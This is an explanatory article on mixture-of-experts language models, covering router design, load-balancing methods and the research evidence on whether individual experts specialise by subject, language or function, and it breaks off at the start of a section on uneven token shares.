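# Mixture-of-experts models and whether individual experts specialise in interpretable features

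## How routing works and what it would mean for an expert to specialise

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model has many small networks, called experts, in positions where an ordinary or "dense" model has one larger network. For each token (a word or a fragment of a word), a router selects a few experts to run, so the model can have far more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, than it uses on any one token. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) compared an MoE model with a dense model that uses the same number of parameters per token. The MoE model reached the dense model's final performance with about a third of the training tokens. This took about half the time rather than a third, because the extra parameters slowed each training step.

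Savings like these explain why the design has spread through large language models. The router and the experts learn together, mostly from the single task of predicting the next token, and nobody assigns the experts subjects. Nothing in the design requires each expert to have its own field, such as medicine, French or punctuation, though the word "expert" suggests that it does. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting division of work matches anything a person could name, partly because they mean different things by "specialise".

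### Experts and a router in place of one network

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents each token by a vector of numbers, its hidden state. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the vector has 2,880 entries, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Each layer of the transformer updates the vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the hidden state. Leaving out normalisation, a layer that receives the hidden state $h$ computes

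$$u = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h' = u + \text{FFN}(u).$$

The feed-forward network (FFN) multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Its neurons are the entries of the vector between the two matrices.

An MoE layer leaves attention alone and replaces the one feed-forward network with $N$ of them, $E_1$ to $E_N$, each with its own weights. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, give the standard computation. The router is a learned matrix $W_r$. Multiplying it by the token's hidden state $x$ yields one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

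$$r = W_r x, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j}}.$$

Only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run. This is top-k routing. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of those experts, the layer's output is a weighted sum,

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i \, E_i(x),$$

where $g_i$ is the routing weight of expert $i$. Models differ in how they set it. In Switch Transformers and in OLMoE-1B-7B, the model that Muennighoff and colleagues released, $g_i$ is simply $p_i$. In gpt-oss-20b the softmax covers only the selected experts, so that their weights sum to one. Dividing each selected $p_i$ by the total of the selected values gives the same result.

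Suppose a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and the router's scores for some token are 1, 2, −1 and 0.

| Expert | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Softmax value | Weight if renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | does not run |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | does not run |

The layer runs experts 2 and 1 and skips experts 3 and 4. With renormalised weights, the output is $0.73\,E_2(x) + 0.27\,E_1(x)$; without renormalisation, the weights stay at 0.64 and 0.24.

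The router has no hidden layer, so the boundary between any two experts is flat. Expert 2 outscores expert 1 exactly when $(w_2 - w_1)\cdot x > 0$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the corresponding rows of $W_r$. A router can therefore separate French from English, or nouns from verbs, only if earlier layers have already encoded the difference along some direction in the hidden state.

Each layer also has its own router and experts, so expert 5 in one layer has no connection with expert 5 in the next. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 48 layers with 128 experts each (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025), which makes 6,144 experts to describe.

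Training adjusts weights by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. Choosing the top $k$ experts is all or nothing, so it has no useful gradient, and the router learns through the routing weights. If a larger share of expert 2's output would have improved the prediction, training raises that expert's score for similar hidden states. Fedus and colleagues found that models trained with $k = 1$ worked well, although researchers had thought that a router needed at least two running experts to compare. Such a model has to use the plain softmax value as its weight, because a renormalised weight on a single expert would always equal 1 and the router would learn nothing from it.

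### Why routers collapse, and how training prevents it

An expert learns only from the tokens it processes. If one expert happens to start slightly ahead, the router sends it more tokens, so it improves faster than the others and the router selects it even more often. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) described this loop and measured its effect in a language model with 256 experts, four of which ran per token. Without any balancing of load across experts, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load, or more than a quarter of all tokens. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better, was 39.8. With balancing, it fell to between 35.6 and 35.7, and the strength of the balancing made little difference.

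Muennighoff and colleagues saw the same thing in a modern transformer. Without balancing, the router in the first MoE layer initially sent every token to one expert. It later sent some tokens to a second expert, but the other experts were almost unused and still took up memory.

Imbalance also slows computation, because large models spread their experts over many chips and the busiest chip holds up the others. Fedus and colleagues capped the number of tokens an expert could take from each batch, the group of tokens processed together in one training step. A token sent to a full expert skipped the layer and kept its hidden state unchanged. This typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

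The usual remedy is load balancing through an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty that training minimises alongside prediction error. In the Switch Transformer form it is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that went to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average of the softmax value $p_i$ over the batch, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Fedus and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01.

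When four experts are used evenly, every $f_i$ and every $P_i$ is 1/4. The sum of the products $f_i P_i$ is $4 \times \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{1}{4}$, and multiplying by $N = 4$ gives 1. If all tokens go to expert 1 with full confidence, $f_1 = P_1 = 1$ and the result is 4. If all tokens go to expert 1 but its average softmax value is 0.7, the result is 2.8. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the three penalties are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.028. Since $f_i$ is a count, it passes no gradient to the router, but $P_i$ does, with a gradient of $\alpha N f_i$. The penalty therefore pushes hardest against the probability of the busiest expert.

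Both quantities are averages over a batch, so even use of experts is no evidence either way about whether they specialise. If a batch contains four equally common subjects and the router sends each to a different one of four experts with probability 1, the loss is 1 before scaling. The loss is also 1 if the router spreads every subject evenly over the four experts.

But the penalty can pull the router away from the choice that would predict best. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), a strong penalty harms the main task partly because balancing conflicts with specialisation. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) proposed doing without the penalty. Their method gives every expert a bias $b_i$, selects the experts with the highest $p_i + b_i$, and weights their outputs by $p_i$ alone. After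 each batch, it lowers the bias of every expert with an above-average load and raises the bias of every expert with a below-average load, using the same small fixed step (0.001 in their main experiments).

In the four-expert example, 200 batches of overload would lower expert 1's bias to −0.2 and its selection value from 0.24 to 0.04. If expert 4 had no bias, its selection value of 0.09 would then be higher than expert 1's, so experts 2 and 4 would run, with unchanged weights of 0.64 and 0.09.

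In a model with 1 billion parameters, the bias method cut the excess load on the busiest expert from 72% above the even share to 4% and improved perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50. Results were similar in a model three times larger. The gain in prediction is small, and both methods remain in use. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the bias method matched or slightly outperformed the balancing loss in short trials. It says the developers kept the loss because existing open-source software for running models already supported that design.

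A router can also select a fixed number of tokens for each expert, which guarantees perfect balance. But whether a token is selected for an expert can then depend on later tokens, which a model that writes text from left to right does not yet have. OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b instead select experts for each token, using that token's scores.

### Smaller experts and shared experts

Early MoE transformers tended to have a few large experts per layer. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) argued that this works against specialisation, which it defined as each expert acquiring "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". With only 8 or 16 experts per layer, each has to handle a wide mixture of material. Different experts also end up storing the same common knowledge, because processing any kind of token requires it.

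They addressed the mixture problem with fine-grained experts, splitting every expert into several smaller ones and running proportionally more of them, which keeps the parameter count and computation the same. A layer that runs 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four gives a layer that runs 8 of 64, with 4,426,165,368 possible combinations. Muennighoff and colleagues tested the idea while holding computation constant. Going from 8 experts to 32 improved scores on two standard benchmarks by around 10%, and going to 64 added another 1–2%.

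To address the duplicated knowledge, Dai and colleagues set aside one or more shared experts, which bypass the router and run for every token. They hoped these would learn what all tokens need, leaving the routed experts free to differ. Support for this is mixed. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced one of 32 routed experts with a shared one, the model did slightly worse. They noted that this cut the possible combinations of experts from 35,960 to 4,495. The Mellum 2 developers found that a shared expert consistently reduced speed with no measurable gain in quality. Neither experiment measured whether the routed experts became easier to describe, so these results only address the effect on performance.

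Most interpretability work on MoE models uses open models of moderate size, while the largest open models use many more, smaller experts. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, lists 896 routed experts per layer, of which 16 run.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | $k$ | Share that runs | Possible combinations per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 4.4 billion |
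| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 35,960 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.25% | 1.4 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | about 7 × 10³³ |

The share that runs is the layer's routing sparsity, and a smaller share means sparser routing. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B have no shared experts, while Kimi K3 has two. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked first among open-weight models on the Agent Arena leaderboard in November 2026 (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家). The same article describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further reinforcement learning and some new attention layers. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka) also places the difference in attention, so K3's expert counts very probably hold for K3.1 Pro.

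### Where the hope of specialisation comes from

The idea of dividing a problem between experts is much older than the transformer. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton trained several networks together with a gating network, the forerunner of the router. For each training example, the gate shifted weight towards the experts that had predicted better than average, and each expert learned from the example in proportion to its share of the credit. An expert that was slightly better on one kind of input would receive more of that input and improve further, while the other experts shifted to different inputs. Each would end up with its own region of the inputs, hence "local". The same feedback produces collapse when one expert becomes better than the others on all inputs.

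In an experiment from the same period, Hampshire and Waibel (1992) trained six experts to recognise speech sounds from six Japanese speakers. Five speakers each got their own expert, but the system handled the sixth, a man, with a blend of the experts for the other three men. This fell short of the hoped-for one expert per speaker, though a person could still describe how the system worked.

In these early systems, the mixture was the whole model, and typically every expert ran on every input. In 2013, David Eigen and colleagues proposed using mixtures as layers inside a deeper network. Shazeer and colleagues then made the layer sparse, with up to thousands of experts but only a handful running per token. They placed it between the layers of a recurrent network, the dominant design for language before the transformer.

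They also reported that their experts became "highly specialized based on syntax and semantics". Their evidence came from an English-to-French translation model with 2,048 experts in one layer. For each expert, they sorted the inputs in a training batch by routing weight and looked at the words around the highest-ranked positions. Expert 381 had "researchers", "innovation" and "scientist" at the top of its list. Expert 2004 had "rapidly", "swiftly" and "drastically". Expert 752 had the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a central" and "taken a leading". They described this as the article introducing the object of a verb phrase about importance or leadership.

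The examples are striking and helped set expectations for later work. But they cover only three of 2,048 experts, and they show only the inputs with the highest weights for each. They leave out an expert's other tokens, which may be most of what it processes. The inputs shown share a topic for one expert, a meaning expressed by adverbs and adjectives for another, and a grammatical construction for the third, so it was never clear from this evidence what kind of category to expect an expert to match.

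### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Much recent work on the question uses terms from research on dense models. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, for example that the text is in French or that a quotation is still open. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of the model's activations, the vectors it computes as it runs.

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, and text has many more properties than that. Nelson Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that neural networks use superposition, which means they store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Take three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is active, the reading along its own direction is 1, and the readings along the other two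 are −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero, as neural networks commonly do, recovers the right answer. When features 1 and 2 are both active, they interfere, and the reading for each is only 0.5. Superposition is therefore useful as long as the features rarely occur together.

This kind of overlap makes individual neurons hard to interpret. Each neuron corresponds to one axis of the space, so if feature directions do not line up with the axes, a neuron will respond to several features. A neuron is called polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to only one.

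Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a widely used attempt to undo the overlap. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, who apply them to routing, use a version that rewrites an activation $x$ as a much longer vector $z$ in which only the $s$ largest entries survive, and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}},\, s\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

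Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ to minimise the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Each entry of $z$ is an SAE latent, and a person or a language model can try to label it by reading the passages in which it is active. Ideally each latent corresponds to one feature, but training does not guarantee this because it optimises only for accurate reconstruction from few active entries.

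A proposed description of an expert, whether in terms of latents or in plain English, should allow someone to predict when the expert runs. Researchers often score such predictions with F1. Precision is the fraction of the predicted tokens that really went to the expert, and recall is the fraction of the expert's tokens that the prediction caught. F1 is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

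which runs from 0 to 1. What counts as a good score depends on how often the expert runs. In gpt-oss-20b the average expert processes 12.5% of tokens. Predicting that it always runs has a precision of 0.125 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.22. For the average routed expert in Kimi K3 the same empty prediction scores about 0.035. An F1 of 0.3 would be a poor result in the first model and a substantial one in the second.

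### Four claims about an expert

To say that an expert specialises may mean any of the following:

- The tokens sent to the expert have something in common.
- The neurons inside it respond to single concepts.
- Its output does one describable job.
- The model depends on it for that job.

Published definitions often cover more than one of these claims. Lasy and colleagues, for instance, describe a general "Specialisation Hypothesis" that experts handle different parts of the data or different types of computation. The first part is about which tokens an expert receives, and the second is about what it does with them. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence and can be true even if others are false.

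Claims about which tokens an expert receives are the easiest to check, since a researcher only has to record the router's selections. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, stress that a linear router gives similar scores to similar hidden states, so an expert's tokens will always have something in common in their hidden states. A person may not be able to name what they share, though, and a good name would have to fit most of the expert's tokens and exclude most others. "Handles medical text" is a poor description of an expert that also receives a lot of other text, even if it receives medical text more often than other experts do.

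The neurons in an expert can be more or less specialised than the expert itself. An expert might receive only French text and still have neurons that each respond to a mix of unrelated things, such as cookery, verb endings and place names. An expert that receives a wide variety of tokens might also contain neurons that each respond to a single concept. Testing this requires examining the expert's activations, because a record of the router's choices doesn't show how individual neurons respond.

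An expert's job is defined by its output, the vector it adds to the hidden state. One could describe that output by its effects, such as making a closing bracket more likely as the next token. The tokens an expert receives are not enough to show what it does with them. An expert that receives every opening bracket might help track nesting in computer code and do something unrelated in prose. Two experts that receive entirely different tokens might also perform the same operation, which is the redundancy that Dai and colleagues set out to remove.

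To test whether a model depends on an expert, researchers remove or silence the expert, a procedure known as ablation, and measure how much performance drops. Removing an expert with a clearly describable job may have little effect, because the other selected experts or a shared expert supply the same information, or because the router's next choice takes its place. A large drop is also hard to interpret. If performance on medical questions falls after an ablation, the expert may have held medical knowledge, or it may have done something more general that medical questions require. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to compare the drop with the drop on other subjects and with the drop from removing other experts that run equally often.

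## The view that experts divide the work by subject or language

The most intuitive account of an MoE model is that it sends text on different subjects or in different languages to different experts. A medical question would run mainly through one group of experts in each layer, and a Python program through another. Researchers usually test this by counting how often the router selects each expert for text from a known domain, such as scientific papers or Spanish news.

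### Domains and vocabulary in OLMoE

Muennighoff and colleagues turned this counting into two measures and applied them to OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 8 of 64 experts per layer. The domain specialisation of expert $E_i$ for a domain $D$ is

$$\text{domain specialisation}(E_i, D) = \frac{N_{E_i,D}}{N_D},$$

where $N_D$ is the number of tokens from the domain and $N_{E_i,D}$ is the number of those tokens for which the expert runs. If the router ignored domains and used all experts evenly, every value would be 8/64, or 12.5%.

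Many experts were far from that level on domains with distinctive text. One expert in the first layer ran for nearly all tokens from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. In layer 7, near the middle of the model, tokens from arXiv papers and GitHub code often went to the same experts. On C4, a broad crawl of the web, the experts ran at much more similar rates. Mixtral-8x7B, an earlier model with eight large experts per layer, showed almost no domain pattern on the same measure.

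The other measure replaces the domain with a single entry $x$ in the model's vocabulary:

$$\text{vocabulary specialisation}(E_i, x) = \frac{N_{x,E_i}}{N_x}.$$

Here $x$ can be the token the model has just read or the next token. The examples below are for input tokens in layer 7. Only the expert with the highest routing probability for each token is counted, so the chance level is 1/64, or 1.6%.

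| Expert | Input tokens, with the share for which this expert ranked first |
|---|---|
| 7 | Jesus 98%, God 90%, pray 81%, Quran 80% |
| 37 | Sunday, Christmas, Olympic and rugby, 100% each |
| 43 | Iraq 95%, Iranian 92%, Lebanon 90%, Egypt 86% |
| 3 | brother 91%, daughter 78%, father 72%, husband 70% |
| 4 | sq 89%, PCR 46%, median 41% |

These shares are better evidence than the lists of top-ranked inputs that Shazeer and colleagues published in 2017, because each share covers every occurrence of the word in the sample and every expert in the layer. Experts 7 and 43 look much like specialists in religion and geography. However, the sample was small and included words with as few as ten occurrences, so some of the 100% figures are based on little data.

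Muennighoff and colleagues also used the word lists to explain the domain results. Expert 4 favours measurement terms, which are common in scientific papers and probably in code, and it is rarely active on books. Expert 3 favours family words and is among the three most active experts in its layer on books. Vocabulary specialisation was higher in later layers, where routing depended more on the word the model was about to predict than on the word it had just read.

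### DeepSeek's case for many small experts

Dai and colleagues tested whether using many small experts and a shared one encourages experts to take on narrow roles. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters that ran one shared expert and 7 of 63 routed experts for each token. They compared it with a model of the older design, which ran two of 16 large experts for each token. They made the older design's experts 1.5 times the standard size, which gave the two models the same prediction loss on the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources.

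For each token, they then blocked some of the experts with the highest router scores and let the router choose from the rest. The loss rose more in the model with small experts, which suggests that its experts were harder to replace. In another test, they switched off the shared expert and ran one more routed expert instead. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, equivalent to perplexity rising from about 6.1 to 11.2.

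Neither test used topic labels, so the tests can't show whether an expert is hard to replace because it specialises in chemistry or because it processes commas. The damage from removing the shared expert is unsurprising, because the rest of the model was trained with it always present. The results support the claim that small experts duplicate each other less. The subject view requires this to be true, but the results don't show how the experts divide the work.

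The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) later provided evidence on topics. It compared two test models with about 16 billion parameters each, one trained with a balancing loss and the other with the bias method described in the previous section. For three domains of the Pile, DeepSeek's researchers divided the number of tokens each expert received by the number it would receive under even routing. This relative load varied more by domain in the model trained with the bias method.

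The paper's explanation is that the balancing loss applied to each sequence of text separately, so a document entirely about mathematics had to spread its tokens over all the experts, including any better suited to something else. The bias method balances load only over a whole batch, so one document can use a few experts heavily as long as other documents use the rest. In models with 1 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.258 with balancing per sequence and 2.253 with the bias method. A balancing loss computed over the whole batch also gave 2.253, so the scope of the balancing seems to matter more than the method.

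This is reasonable evidence that domain specialists emerge more readily when training permits them. It is weaker evidence that they are useful, because the gain in prediction is tiny and could have come from the router's greater freedom rather than from specialisation. The load measurements come from the test models, which are much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

The routing function can make a larger difference. *ReMoE* (2024) compared an ordinary eight-expert model with one whose router ran every expert with a positive score, instead of a fixed number for each token. Most experts in the ordinary model received a similar share of tokens from all six domains tested. In the other model, a single expert in a middle layer received more than half the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. All three contain a lot of code or mathematical markup, so even this expert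 may have specialised in a kind of notation rather than a subject.

### Languages and tasks

Languages allow a cleaner comparison than subjects, because researchers can use translations to hold the content fixed. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same passages in English and 12 other languages to study OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. For each passage and layer, they averaged the router's softmax values over all tokens. They then measured how far the resulting distribution over experts diverged from that of the English version, on a scale from 0 to 1.

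Divergence was generally high in the early layers, low in the middle and high again at the end. The models thus seem to use partly separate experts for the surface form of each language and shared experts for the content. Earlier work had suggested a similar split in dense models. OLMoE, which is trained mainly on English, showed the pattern clearly only for languages it could partly process, such as French and Chinese. The more closely a language's routing matched that of English in the middle layers, the better the model understood the language. In those layers, the correlation between divergence and reading-comprehension accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 for OLMoE and between −0.40 and −0.60 for gpt-oss-20b.

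To find individual specialists, Bandarkar and colleagues calculated for each expert

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i(\text{target text}) - \bar{a}_i(\text{general English text}),$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the average share of a passage's tokens for which expert $i$ runs. The target text was mathematics, medicine or another language. An expert that runs for 5% of tokens in general English and 35% in mathematics has a $\Delta$ of 0.30. Most experts were close to zero and a few had large positive values. When they counted only experts with a $\Delta$ above 0.3, no expert in any of the four models specialised in both a non-English language and one of the two subjects.

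They called this a "very convincing display of language-task modularity". But the lack of overlap alone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few experts pass the threshold. In the 16 middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, only 9 of 512 experts counted as mathematics experts. If 5% of experts in those layers were language specialists and the two properties were unrelated, the chance of no overlap would still be 63%.

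Their interventions are more persuasive. Switching off language experts in the middle layers, or subject experts in the early and late layers, did little harm. Doing the opposite caused large drops. They then identified subject experts using English text alone and made the router favour them in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages. Average accuracy rose in every case:

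| Model | Mathematics, before and after | Medicine, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% → 78.0% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% → 58.9% | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% → 71.5% | 63.8% → 64.5% |

The gains are small, and Qwen3's accuracy on mathematics in Thai fell by 4.4 points. Bandarkar and colleagues also tuned the threshold and strength of the intervention for each model, so some of the improvement may come from that tuning. Even so, experts chosen on English mathematics helped with mathematics in Swahili, where the gains ranged from 1.2 to 9.6 points, which would be odd if those experts responded only to English vocabulary.

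Other studies had broadly similar results. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also found that the early and late layers were language-specific and the middle layers shared, and that related languages had similar routing. For languages with little training data, the models relied more on experts specific to each language, yet performed worse. *RA-MoE* (2026) identified the experts that a DeepSeek-V2 model used for a set of school mathematics problems in English, Chinese and Spanish. The overlap in experts between languages on this one task was about 8.4 times the overlap between different tasks.

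The split between languages and tasks is clearer in some models than in others. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, compared sets of top experts by their Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average similarity was 0.60 between two languages and 0.19 between a language and a task, which confirms the earlier result. In Command A+, Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40. When they removed groups of experts from Command A+, only the group for Arabic passed all their tests for a separate module.

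Papers on vision models also often report that experts specialise by category. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, cite work by Riquelme and colleagues in which routing matched image classes more closely in deeper layers. In their own model of hand-drawn sketches, the choice of expert had a correlation of 0.802 with the drawing's category, although training had not used the categories. But a version that assigned one expert to each of the five categories reconstructed the drawings less accurately than the best version with learned routing, which had about seven experts. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, trained models on photographs and found that routing mainly separated animate from inanimate things. They then ran every image through every expert and compared the responses.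 One expert appeared to respond most strongly to deer, but a more varied set of images showed that it responded most strongly to grainy textures, which the deer photographs shared.

### The Standing Committee

In January 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues made the most direct challenge to the subject view. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, they argued that the same few experts, which they called a Standing Committee, dominate a layer whatever the subject. They examined OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which runs 6 of 64 routed experts and two shared experts. They used text from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law.

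They defined an expert's contribution index for a domain as its average routing weight,

$$c_{i,\tau} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_\tau}\big[G(x)_i\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_\tau$ is the set of questions from domain $\tau$ and $G(x)_i$ is the softmax value the router gives expert $i$ on question $x$. In each layer they took the $k$ experts with the highest index for each domain and calculated the Jaccard similarity between domains. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. For a model with $k = 8$, two domains that share seven of their eight top experts have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs must have shared seven or eight. Two random sets of 8 experts out of 64 would typically have only one in common.

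They also calculated the Gini coefficient of the index, averaged over domains. This measure of inequality is 0 when all experts contribute equally and approaches 1 when a single expert in a large pool does everything. The values were about 0.90 to 0.95. But even if every domain used the same $k$ of $N$ experts in equal proportions, the coefficient would be $1 - k/N$.

| Model | Average Jaccard | Lowest Jaccard | Gini | $1 - k/N$ |
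|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

The Gini coefficient adds little to the Jaccard result. It is high because all nine domains use the same experts, and it would be almost as high if those experts had equal weight. It is highest in Qwen3 because 8 experts are a smaller fraction of that model's pool.

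An expert was eligible for the committee only if it was among its layer's top $k$ in more than 80% of domains, meaning at least eight of the nine. Yan Wang and colleagues then ranked the eligible experts by contribution within each domain and calculated the mean and variance of each expert's ranks. They kept an expert if no other candidate did better on one of these measures without doing worse on the other. In the layers they chose as representative, the committees had 2 to 5 experts, but many other layers had a committee of one.

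A committee of four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite received 70.5% of the routing weight, the largest share of any committee. This model runs six experts per token, so four experts that ran on every token would receive 67% if all six were weighted equally. OLMoE's committees received between 14.5% and 44%.

To test whether the committees matter, the researchers masked them in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time, and let the remaining experts take over the routing weight. The share of MMLU questions answered correctly fell from 0.39 to 0.12 when they masked an early layer's committee, 0.09 for a middle layer and 0.03 for a late one. The share with no answer rose from 0.03 to between 0.36 and 0.38.

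They do leave some room for subject specialists. In a case study, words such as "the", "in" and "which" went to committee members across domains, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many experts. They concluded that a central group handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, and other experts supply specialised knowledge. However, they counted a link between a word and an expert only if it recurred in at least three domains. Chemical symbols seldom appear in three of the nine domains, so this test was very unlikely to find a stable expert for them.

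### Weaknesses in the committee evidence

By default, Yan Wang and colleagues read the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts commonly end in the same way, for instance with "Answer:", and at that point the model must name an option whatever the subject. The high overlap may therefore result from the prompts' similar endings. Bandarkar and colleagues had considered using the last token in their own study but rejected it, noting that routing changes more from token to token than hidden states do because it depends on factors such as part of speech and position.

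The earlier measurements of OLMoE support the same conclusion. An expert that runs for 12.5% of tokens cannot receive more than 12.5% of the total routing weight, so three such experts could receive at most 37.5%. In OLMoE's last layer, a committee of three received 44%. If that were typical of ordinary text, Muennighoff and colleagues should have seen a few experts running far more often than the rest on C4, but they found fairly balanced use. The concentration probably reflects how the model processes the end of an exam question much more than how it processes text in general.

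A supplementary test partly answers this. Yan Wang and colleagues applied the same procedure to 1,000 passages of web text from C4, which would end on many different words. They again found committees of one to four experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with between 12% and 66% of the routing weight. But the passages came in ten languages, sorted into four groups such as "European" and "Asian", so the test compares languages rather than subjects. Wang and colleagues also don't report Jaccard similarities for this test.

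The C4 and MMLU committees had mostly different members. In the 14 layers for which the study lists C4 committees, only 8 of the 28 C4 members are also in the MMLU committee for the same layer. Chance would produce about one match, so some experts do seem to be prominent in both kinds of text, but the other 20 are hard to reconcile with a fixed core that serves all inputs. Membership also depended on the number of experts running. When the researchers reduced $k$ in OLMoE from 8 to 6, only 39% of the original members remained.

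Yan Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare masking committees with masking random experts, or other experts that run equally often, so masking any busy expert might do the same damage.

The drop in accuracy is suspiciously large. In layer 10, the committee whose masking cut accuracy from 0.39 to 0.09 was a single expert with about 24% of that layer's routing weight. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had lost its knowledge but still chose an option would be right about a quarter of the time. After masking in the late layer, the model answered 62% of questions and got only 3% of the total right, or about 5% of those it answered. This suggests the masking disrupted how the model produced its answers, or how the researchers read them, so the result is weak evidence about general reasoning.

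Salomone and colleagues got a very different result in Command A+, which runs 8 of 128 routed experts and one shared expert. They masked increasing numbers of the routed experts that all types of text used most. Even with 32 masked, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by only about 0.11, with no sudden collapse. They concluded that these widely used experts were redundant.

This comparison also has limits. The accuracy figure comes from a single run on 80 questions, and the model is more than ten times the size of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The study also seems to have selected experts by number and masked the same numbers in every layer, although expert numbers don't correspond across layers. The mask could therefore miss many of the dominant experts in a particular layer.

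Masking a quarter of the experts would be unlikely to miss every committee, though. If each of Command A+'s 32 layers had a committee of three, and the masking hit committee members at random, about 58% of layers, or 18 of the 32, would lose at least one member. If losing one committee in one layer were generally as harmful as the DeepSeek-V2-Lite results imply, Command A+ should have stopped working.

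The challenge holds up only in a narrower form than its title suggests. When a model is about to answer an exam question, the subject of the question has little effect on which experts run. This counts against the simplest picture, in which a legal question and a biology question take separate paths all the way to the answer. It does not show that the earlier words in the question, which contain the legal or biological content, also go to the same experts.

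### What an uneven share of tokens shows

When an expert runs much more often on one domain than on others, the router must be responding to something that distinguishes that domain. Whether the expert's function is to handle that domain depends on several other facts.

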